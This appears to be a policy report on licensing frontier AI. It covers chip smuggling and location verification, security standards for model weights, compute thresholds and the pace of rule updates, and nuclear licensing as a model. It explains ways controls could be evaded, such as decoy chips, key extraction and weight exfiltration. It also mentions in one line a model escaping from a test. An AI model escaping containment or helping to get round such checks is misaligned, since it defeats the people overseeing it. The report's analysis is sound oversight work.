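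The penalties may be too low to change this. BIS can fine an exporter up to twice the value of the transaction, or about $374,000 if that is higher. If it caught a quarter of all smuggling and always imposed the maximum, a smuggler's expected fine would be half the value of the chips (0.25 × 2), compared with a gross profit of between half and all of their value. Prison and confiscation add to the risk, but many brokers live beyond the reach of American courts. Peters has asked Congress for higher maximum fines.

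### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Since inspectors can't visit every data centre, several proposals would have the chips report their location. The simplest method relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The signal has to travel both ways, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away.

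Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip that is meant to be in Johor, the neighbouring part of Malaysia. If the reply arrives within 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 kilometres of the server. The nearest point of Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 1,970 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply within 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the mainland. These limits assume that signals travel at the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, so the true distance over fibre is shorter still, but a regulator should use the higher speed because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

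A smuggler can make a chip look further away than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because the reply can't travel faster than light. A slow reply therefore proves very little about where the chip is. A 30-millisecond reply could come from a chip 4,500 kilometres away, about the distance to Beijing, or from a chip in Johor on a congested network. The regulator could repeat the test at a quieter time, use more servers, or send someone to look.

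The timing is also useless if a different machine replies, which cryptographic identity is meant to prevent. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key. The server sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the server checks the signature against the public one. A decoy in Johor without the key can't sign the number itself. It could forward the request to the real chip in China, but the extra distance would measurably lengthen the reply time.

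This works only as long as nobody copies the key out of the chip. Tamper evidence guards against that, using seals that show when someone has opened the equipment or sensors that erase the key. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also describes power meters and network monitors that owners could add to existing machines. These would show how much energy the chips use, how much data passes between them and whether anyone has interfered with the meters, but not what the chips are computing.

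A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia over the internet, and a location check would correctly place them in Malaysia. A regulator would need the cloud company's customer records to enforce a condition on who uses the chips.

### What a regulator must test first

A licence condition that relies on a faulty location check could cut off honest customers without stopping smugglers. The regulator would therefore have to test the technology before requiring it. The main expenses of testing would be chips, a hardware laboratory, time on a large computing cluster and people to attack the system.

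The number of chips the regulator needs to test depends on how many false alarms it can handle. If it tests *n* randomly chosen chips at known, legal locations and gets no false alarms, it can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies this to the 7 million Nvidia chips shipped by October 2025, assuming all of them had to report.

| Chips tested without a false alarm | Highest plausible rate | False alarms among 7 million chips |
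|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 70,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 700 |

BIS made 1,509 end-use checks in 2023. If each alarm needed its own visit, only the 30,000-chip test would show that the bureau could handle them. But one bad network connection would probably set off alarms across a whole data centre, so a single visit might resolve thousands of them. For the same reason, the sample must include many data centres as well as many chips.

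Buying chips on this scale would be wasteful. At $31,000 each, 300 chips cost $9.3 million and 3,000 cost $93 million, about 40% of BIS's budget. The regulator could instead borrow time on cloud companies' machines and buy only the chips it expected to damage. It should buy those through ordinary dealers, because a manufacturer could prepare special samples.

Engineers at the laboratory would take these chips apart to test whether someone with physical possession could recover a key, defeat a seal or load altered firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. The laboratory would need specialist microscopes, electronic test equipment and perhaps a dozen people with skills that chipmakers and intelligence agencies also want.

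The regulator would use the cluster to test how chips behave under load. A chip that responds in 3 milliseconds when idle may take longer during a training run with thousands of others. Operators will also want to know how much the checks slow their work. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a month on 1,000 chips would cost about $2.2 million. The regulator would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each new chip generation or major firmware update.

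The people who attack a chip to test its security should be independent of its maker and have what a smuggler would have: the hardware, plenty of time and a reward for success. Surviving a two-week attack is weak evidence of security if a smuggler stands to gain a few hundred million dollars, so the published result should state the length and budget of the attack. The faults found should stay confidential until the maker has repaired them.

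Experts disagree widely about whether the more ambitious hardware can work at all. When the UN board consulted specialists on devices that rival governments could trust, the optimists thought the devices could reach production at scale with two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought them impossible. Timing replies is much less ambitious, and most of the uncertainty is about how well the keys would survive a determined attack.

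### The chip security bills

Congress is close to making some of this compulsory. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval the measures needed to go into the package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

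The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote access to them, and give Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licences. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines.

The March 2026 committee text of the Chip Security Act gives the department a year to impose the requirement, and only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. It allows several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company can move the evidence if it knows when inspectors are coming, and that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. The criticism is fair,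 though the department could still choose random inspections. BIS would need many more officials abroad to carry out audits, or the laboratory and testing programme if it relied on timed replies.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats the account from MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Public trials would answer the industry's best objection, which is that the requirements are untested.

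Nvidia has also argued that building controls into chips would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit and would deter foreign customers. This argument is strong against a remote off switch, which an attacker could use to shut down a data centre, but weaker against a location check, which only has to respond to a query.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. Nvidia could introduce this faster than any regulator. But a smuggler is unlikely to keep the software running, so it would mainly help by giving inspectors a reason to visit when a registered chip stops reporting. BIS would also depend on Nvidia's records to check Nvidia's own sales.

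### Protecting model weights

Someone can steal a model's weights without moving a chip across a border. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, provides the usual scale for judging a developer's defences against such theft. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers to stop | Rough size of the operation |
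|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

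AI has made these budgets out of date. An amateur with a model like Mythos, which could complete the British institute's simulated network attack, may now be closer to level 2 or 3. If the regulator wrote only "level 3" into a licence condition, it would have to keep updating what that meant.

An inspector checking a developer against level 4 or 5 would start by finding every copy of the weights, including backups and copies on researchers' machines. The inspector would then check who can reach each copy, whether one person can do so alone, and how the company vets those people. The inspector would also need to check the buildings, the suppliers of servers and firmware, and the software that runs on the machines. Finally, a team of professional attackers should try to steal the weights. Reviewing documents can't replace this test, because a company may sincerely believe in a defence that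 doesn't work.

A company can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast the machines that hold them can send out data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in under 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. At one megabyte per second, copying takes more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit must still leave room for the machines to answer customers. A service that produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, needs a limit high enough to let out a terabyte every three days. An inspector would therefore check the limit on each group of machines and look for routes that bypass it.

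Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It said its protections at that stage did not cover sophisticated state attackers, which puts levels 4 and 5 roughly out of scope.

BIS has few people who could carry out such an inspection. The National Security Agency has the most relevant experience, in both attack and defence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency already approves contractors' buildings for classified work and vets their staff. The Energy Department's laboratories can examine hardware. CISA would be a natural choice for routine inspections if it weren't so short of staff. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre has similar expertise. A licensing body could borrow specialists from these agencies for the hardest cases, but the agencies have other urgent work. The specialists would also need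 clear rules about what they could do with a company's secrets.

RAND's report said that no company could reach level 5 without help from the national security agencies. In 2025 a group of security specialists formed the SL5 Task Force to work out how developers could reach that level. Its draft recommendations of November 2025 cover machines, networks, suppliers, buildings and staff, and concentrate on changes that take years to make. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

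Most such designs include chips that keep data encrypted while processing it. The UN board doubts that the current versions would withstand every state attacker, and expects more sophisticated hardware to take several years to reach enough of the world's computers. A regulator that demanded level 5 today would in effect ban frontier models. It could instead require level 3 or 4 now and make developers show progress at each licence renewal on work that takes longer, such as new buildings and redesigned hardware.

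## Compute thresholds: how quickly a rule can be rewritten

Like RAND's security levels, the rule that decides which models need a licence can go out of date. Governments have mostly used a compute threshold, and its history since 2023 shows how long officials take to rewrite a technical rule after the technology changes.

### Why governments count operations

Ideally a regulator would select models by the harm they could do, but nobody can measure that before a model exists, whereas developers know before training roughly how much compute they will use. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues describe other advantages of using compute. Models trained with more of it generally perform better, outsiders can check the amount afterwards, and large training runs cost so much that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Pistillo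 and colleagues recommend using the threshold only to choose which models to examine.

A compute threshold also gives the regulator early warning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes that developers notify the regulator three or four weeks before training starts. Training usually takes two to four months, so the regulator would have roughly three to five months to prepare its tests.

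There are two ways to calculate training compute:

- number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × share of peak speed achieved;
- 6 × number of active parameters × number of training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for each token. The formula multiplies by 6 because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the second formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more.

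The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold covered the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was aimed at the next generation, so it required reports on models above 10²⁶, about five times GPT-4's figure. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

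Neither general threshold marks a known point at which models become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that no research singles out 10²⁶ and that most supporters of a Californian bill with the same threshold defended it as a rough proxy.

### What weakened the measure

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its results improve when it has more time to think, but the threshold does not count that extra computation because it happens after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU and US thresholds and the UK's voluntary code all ignored computation at run time. In the British institute's hacking tests, the same models managed much longer tasks with a bigger token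 budget, so rules that ignore run-time computation can miss much of what a model is able to do.

Further training has become more important too. Developers used to spend about 99% of their training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 observers put the share for later stages at 10% to 20%. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. With gains that large, a model just under the EU threshold could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

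Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules built on pretraining could lose their effect just as other methods took over. Whether pretraining has stopped producing gains is disputed, but the threshold becomes less reliable even if it hasn't, because developers can combine all these methods.

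How to count the computation used to train a model is also open to dispute. Developers restart failed runs, try techniques that turn out not to work, and use models to write training data for other models. A regulator has to decide which of this computation counts towards the threshold, and companies close to the threshold will look for a definition that keeps them under it.

### A worked example

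DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was released in January 2025, six months after Llama 3.1 405B, and took less than a tenth as much compute to train. It is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with further training in reasoning. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. By DeepSeek's figures, the further training added about 5% to the chip-hours, which brings the total to roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

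| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Position relative to the EU threshold | Nearly four times above it | About a third of it |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 23.3% | 79.8% |
| Postgraduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 51.1% | 71.5% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 24.5% | 49.2% |

The scores come from DeepSeek's technical reports. They measure general ability rather than danger, but general ability is what the threshold is meant to track. A regulator that relied on compute alone would have tested Llama but not R1.

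The hardware formula leaves it unclear which side of the threshold V3 was on. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 chips for about 57 days. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and the usual 20% to 60% of peak speed, that is between 2 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations. But DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the chips' peak speed and raises the range to between 4 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵. An inspector who knew only the chips and the dates could not rule out a breach. Erben and colleagues therefore want developers to report both calculations.

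The European Commission can designate an individual model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could do so for ESM3, a biology model trained with 10²⁴ operations. This power is useful, but somebody has to notice the model and assess it. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumed" suggests, because it gives a busy office a definite cut-off.

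### Up or down?

Officials updating the threshold first have to decide whether to lower or raise it. Lowering it would keep it covering models of the same ability as algorithms improve. But training runs are also growing, and without a higher threshold the rule would cover too many models for the regulator to examine.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, counted one model available in the EU in July 2024 whose developer had officially reported using more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, plus a few that outsiders estimated to be above that level. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates up to August 2026 range from 25 such models to about 2,000. The EU AI Office's safety unit has 36 people, enough to assign one to each of 25 models, but with 2,000 models each person would have about 56.

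Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But the compute used for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only 17 to 20 months of growth. The EU agreed on its figure in December 2023. If the trend has continued, training runs are now 64 to 125 times larger than they were then, and even 10²⁶ would be too low to single out the most advanced models.

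*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the research group Institute for Law & AI, describes the same cycle in American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. In 1991 the controls covered computers capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, including three times in 2000, to 85,000 million. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine would have worked. Changing the limit took months, but the government kept the measure itself until 2006.

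### How long each legal route takes

**American orders and rules.** A president can set a compute threshold quickly by executive order, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Biden's order set the 10²⁶ threshold immediately, as an interim figure, and let the commerce secretary change it. On 11 September 2024, 317 days later, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It took comments for a month but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden issued it.

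In ordinary American rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, collects comments, answers the important ones, publishes the final rule and normally waits at least 30 days before it takes effect. In a 2009 study of 16 rules, Congress's auditors found that the process took about four years on average and ranged from about one year to nearly 14. The sample is small and old, and agencies spent much of that time on analysis before publishing a proposal.

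An agency can act faster with an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. To use one, the agency needs "good cause" or permission from Congress, and companies can challenge its reasons in court. The Commerce Department used an interim final rule in October 2023, after Nvidia had redesigned its chips to fit under the previous year's limits. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the new controls took effect less than a week after the announcement. But the department had taken about a year to decide on a response, which gave Nvidia that long to sell the redesigned chips.

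The EU AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary through a delegated act, a measure that fills in details of an existing law. Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, and can extend that to six.

Deciding to start has taken longer. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief governments on the update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. An internal note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) called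 this an early test of whether the Act can keep up. Ansari listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force in September 2026, more than 13 months after the plan to brief governments was reported. More engineers would hardly have helped, since the Commission had its experts' recommendation in 2025.

The EU puts much of the detail for frontier models in a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts began drafting it with companies and campaigners on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the legal deadline.

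Amending the Act took less time than writing the code. The European Commission proposed this year's amendments on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's final regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. The original Act took more than three years.

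California's 2025 frontier AI law also sets its threshold at 10²⁶. It requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes. The legislature has to pass them, and an ordinary Californian law takes effect on 1 January of the following year. A change recommended on the first deadline would therefore normally take a year to take effect.

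In 2026 about two months separated Anthropic's Mythos from Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from GPT-6 Astra. Some gaps between releases are longer, but the table uses two months to show how many models one company could release while officials rewrite a rule.

| Route | Time | Models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| US interim final rule, once officials have decided | Under a week | 0 |
| EU delegated act, after the Commission adopts it | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 3 |
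| Amendment of the EU's AI Act | 231 days | 3 or 4 |
| EU code of practice | 283 days | 4 or 5 |
| US executive order to proposed reporting rule | 317 days | 5 |
| California, from recommendation to new law | About a year | 6 |
| Ordinary US rulemaking, average of 16 rules | About 4 years | 24 |

These times start at different points, so their scale matters more than their order. Only the interim rule is reliably quicker than the next release, but its time excludes the hardest part, which comes first.

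### Putting less in the rule

One remedy is to write less detail into the law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that names the exact test protocol a developer must follow. The principle still applies when the technology changes, while the rule is easier to obey and enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as the science becomes more settled.

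This advice depends on several assumptions stated in the chapter, including that safety practices are still immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The last is the most doubtful. A fairly junior official can check whether a company ran a named test, but deciding whether a company's new test is good enough takes someone who could have designed it, and that person may have to defend the decision in court. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles cost more to enforce, and want governments to build expertise urgently. Until that happens, companies regulated by principles could be left to judge their own compliance.

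Developers also may not know whether they have complied until the regulator tells them, though the largest companies can cope with that uncertainty. For a security condition, where good practice is better established, a regulator could write firm rules from the start, such as requiring two people to approve access to model weights.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. The list of covered companies would change more slowly than a list of covered models, and accountants could do much of the checking. The regulator could also address risks that don't come from any one model, such as sabotage by an employee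 or the theft of a valuable algorithm.

A spending threshold would leave companies fairly certain about whether the rule applies to them, since they know what they spend, although lawyers could argue about which research counts. The sample definition, for example, depends partly on whether a developer aims at abilities comparable to human cognition. A more serious weakness is that the threshold would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by further training a model whose weights are public. A government could keep a power to designate such companies individually, as the EU can with models.

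Once the companies are chosen, the regulator would still have to decide which of their models to test. A large developer may produce dozens of versions a year, and the regulator would need technical staff to pick out the ones worth testing. A compute threshold could help them do that, even if it isn't used to decide which companies the law covers.

### Changing one licence at a time

A licensing body could also put the details in each company's licence and change them by written notice. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does this with the firms it authorises. It can restrict a firm's activities, immediately if it considers that necessary, and the firm can challenge the decision at a tribunal.

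An AI law might require a developer to test its models for hacking ability, while the licence set the token budget for those tests. The regulator could raise that budget within weeks. To let companies plan, the regulator could apply ordinary changes only to training runs that had not yet begun and save immediate changes for emergencies.

Every change would need an engineer to justify it and a lawyer to make sure it could survive an appeal. With ten licensees each reviewed twice a year, the regulator would have 20 reviews to do annually, plus any emergencies. A small team could manage that, but not if a low threshold brought in hundreds of companies. The team would also have to keep the licences consistent, or explain why one company faced stricter conditions than its competitor.

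Changing rules quickly has its own risks. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable in effect imposed a condition on one company by notice, and the government sent it without comparing the model with older ones. A law that lets a regulator change licences quickly should therefore require the regulator to publish its criteria and give reasons, and should guarantee the company an appeal that is decided before its next model is ready.

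## US nuclear licensing: inspectors and independent calculations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has granted, changed and enforced technical licences since 1975, and nobody can build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without one. The NRC oversees 95 power reactors, along with fuel factories, waste stores and the radioactive materials that hospitals and industry use. It has far more technical staff than any AI oversight body, and its engineers can check a company's calculations by doing their own. Critics have long complained that this checking is too slow.

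### What the NRC costs and who pays

Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) $971.5 million for fiscal 2026, about 65 times the budget of the American AI testing centre. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* lists 2,802 full-time posts, but its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 projects that only about 2,450 will be filled for the year. The Trump administration has asked for $892.3 million and 2,606 posts for fiscal 2027.

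Companies pay for most of this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets a target of $818.8 million in fees, or 84% of the budget. Annual fees on licence holders account for $630.6 million, and charges for particular reviews and inspections account for the other $188.2 million.

The NRC's standard charge for a review is $337 an hour. It calculates this rate by dividing $788.9 million of salaries, support and overheads by the 2.34 million hours it expects 1,582 staff to spend on licensing, inspection and similar work. The rate was $318 a year earlier and rose mainly because the agency had lost staff, so the overheads were spread over fewer hours. Applicants with advanced reactor designs pay only the part of the rate that covers the reviewers' salaries and benefits, which is $154 an hour.

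The NRC estimated that reviewing Long Mott, a planned four-reactor plant in Texas, would cost $10.4 million. At the standard hourly rate, that is about 31,000 hours, or a year's work for 21 people. The UK's AI Security Institute has 100 technical staff, enough for about five reviews of that size at once if they did nothing else.

### Questions first, then calculations

An applicant submits a safety case, which describes what could go wrong at the plant and includes calculations of how the plant would respond. NRC staff first decide whether it is complete enough to review. Specialists in each field then read it and send the company formal questions. Between April and June 2026 they sent 69 about operating reactors and 103 about fuel facilities. The answers become part of the record, and the company has to stand by them. Staff also audit the company's underlying calculations, which can settle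 many points without a formal question.

For the parts of the case that matter most, or where the safety margin looks thin, the staff may do a confirmatory analysis, which means recalculating the result with computer programs that the NRC owns or controls. Suppose an applicant calculates that after a large pipe breaks, the metal tubes around the fuel will reach 1,000°C before emergency water cools them. The legal limit for conventional reactors is 1,204°C. NRC engineers build their own model of the plant in TRACE, the agency's program for simulating water and steam, and enter the same break. A result of 1,020°C would support the applicant. If they got 1,180°C, they would want to know why, and might find that the company had assumed the water arrives sooner than it would. They can also make the break bigger or disable a valve in the model to see how quickly the margin disappears.

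National laboratories maintain other computer programs for the NRC. Sandia's MELCOR simulates accidents in which the fuel melts, and Oak Ridge's SCALE calculates nuclear reactions and radiation. Researchers test such programs against experiments, and this work is slow and easy to cut. The administration's 2027 budget request would reduce reactor research, and the NRC's research office did not start or finish any major projects between April and June 2026.

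The NRC's confirmatory analysis is only partly independent, because the applicant supplies the dimensions and materials used in the model. The analysis can show that the applicant's calculation is wrong, but inspectors still have to check that the applicant builds what it described.

### The AP1000 shield building

Westinghouse's large AP1000 reactor sits inside a thick shield building, which protects it from storms and impacts and holds a tank of emergency cooling water on the roof. The NRC had already approved the design when Westinghouse proposed making much of the building from prefabricated steel modules filled with concrete. In October 2009, after about a year of questions, NRC staff told Westinghouse that it had not shown the new structure could withstand the required loads, such as those from earthquakes and tornadoes. Westinghouse strengthened the design and supported it with new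 tests.

In May 2011 the NRC's chairman announced that staff checks had found more problems, including in Westinghouse's calculation of the peak pressure inside the reactor's containment during an accident. The company had to correct its work again. The NRC approved the amended design that December, over the written objection of one of its structural engineers, who thought part of the wall was still too brittle.

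The NRC found the first fault because it employed structural engineers who could see what evidence was missing without needing a computer model of their own. An AI licensing body could work the same way, provided its reviewers had run enough tests themselves to notice, for example, that a developer had stopped its hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens. Finding a wrong number in a calculation takes more work, because someone has to redo the calculation.

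A company may also hide a weakness it knows about. In 2014 GE Hitachi paid $2.7 million to settle the US Justice Department's allegation that it had concealed known flaws in its analysis of a reactor component, the steam dryer. The settlement did not establish liability. An AI regulator that relied entirely on a developer's own results would have little defence against such concealment. It would need the raw test records, the right to choose some of the test settings, and enough compute to repeat a sample of the tests.

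An AI regulator has an easier job than the NRC in one respect, because it can run the actual model as often as its budget allows. The NRC can't melt down a reactor as a test, so it has to calculate what would happen. But it is difficult to know what a good result from an AI model proves, because there is no theory comparable to the physics that lets engineers work out how a reactor will behave in untested conditions.

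### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The company that runs the plant must give them an office. Once they have shown identification and followed the access rules, it must also let them go without delay wherever its regular employees can. The company's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors watch repairs and tests, read the plant's logs, sit in on meetings, and call in specialists when they need them. The NRC generally moves inspectors to another site after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the company. They also may not own shares in the companies they oversee.

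NRC inspectors, including visiting teams, recorded 299 findings in 2025. The agency graded 293 of them green, meaning very low safety significance, and six white, the next level up. It has issued no yellow or red findings, the two most serious grades, since at least the start of 2023. Small findings are still useful because a badly kept log or a skipped test can show that a company is getting careless before anything breaks.

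The total was down from 489 in 2024. A government shutdown in autumn 2025 prevented some inspections, so the drop isn't evidence that plants became safer. The 2026 figures will be even harder to compare, because in April the NRC changed the criteria for which minor problems inspectors must record.

The NRC has also cut back its inspections. Since July 2026, specialist teams have carried out a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years, and smaller teams have checked at the same interval how well companies find and fix their own faults. The agency is also moving towards observing mock attacks that companies run on their own plants. In testimony published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), its Republican chair, Shelley Moore Capito, welcomed the new programme because it would save staff and money. Lighter inspection may be reasonable for reactors with decades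 of operating records, but an AI regulator would have no such record to justify letting developers run their own mock attempts to steal model weights.

Resident inspectors would fill a gap in AI oversight. The EU's AI Office depends on companies, journalists and outside researchers to learn that a model has escaped from a test. An inspector on site could ask about it the next morning, and could see whether staff were using an unapproved model internally. Two inspectors at each of ten developers would be only 20 people, but they would have to read training code and access logs as easily as a reactor inspector reads a control panel, and a developer might well try to hire them.

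### Did slow licensing deter new reactors?

NRC staff took 41 months to review the first design from NuScale, a small-reactor company. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the application. The NRC took almost four years to license Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the first AP1000 reactors in the United States.

Some of the delay came from the rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which campaigns for advanced reactors, points out that the NRC wrote its licensing procedures for large water-cooled plants, so companies with other designs have had to argue over which requirements apply. Incomplete applications led to further rounds of questions. Public hearings on disputed points began only after the staff had finished their technical review, and often took years.

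In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump blamed the NRC for the shortage of new reactors and accused it of charging by the hour for drawn-out reviews. Companies that expect years of fees before they can build may well never apply, and they don't appear in any statistics. But licensing can't be the whole explanation. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors. Utilities completed only two, Vogtle 3 and 4, years late and at roughly double the planned cost. The owners of the other 12 abandoned or shelved them, mostly because of construction costs and cheap natural gas.

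### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in July 2024, lowered the hourly fee for advanced reactors and gave the NRC new powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. The 2025 order called for a final decision within 18 months on a new reactor and within 12 months on keeping an existing one running. The NRC has adopted matching schedules but has left binding deadlines to a later rule. Since October 2026 it has also capped the fees for a review. If a review costs more than its cap, the applicant stops paying, and existing licence holders will probably cover the difference through their annual fees.

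Hearings now start as soon as the NRC accepts that there is an issue to dispute, and they run alongside the technical review. The agency expects most to finish in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Another new rule lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, as long as they identify any differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). An NRC official credits AI tools with shortening reviews (Graham, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, 2026).

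| Review | Application accepted | Staff's final safety evaluation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale, complete new design | March 2017 | August 2020 | 41 months |
| Long Mott, permit to build four reactors | May 2025 | Scheduled for November 2026 | 18 months |
| Clinch River, permit to build one reactor | July 2025 | June 2026 | Under 12 months |
| AP1000, renewal of an approved design | April 2026 | Scheduled for August 2026 | 4 months |

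The table makes the improvement look larger than it is. A construction permit requires only a preliminary design, and the NRC must review the final design before Long Mott or Clinch River can operate. Still, the agency finished the Clinch River evaluation five months early. In March 2026 it gave TerraPower the first permit in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water, also months ahead of schedule. In *Opening Remarks of Ranking Member Whitehouse*, Sheldon Whitehouse (2026), the senior Democrat on Capito's committee, quotes TerraPower's chief executive as saying, "The NRC is no longer the big concern." The chief executive added that the company had begun to see progress at least four years earlier, which would be well before the executive order.

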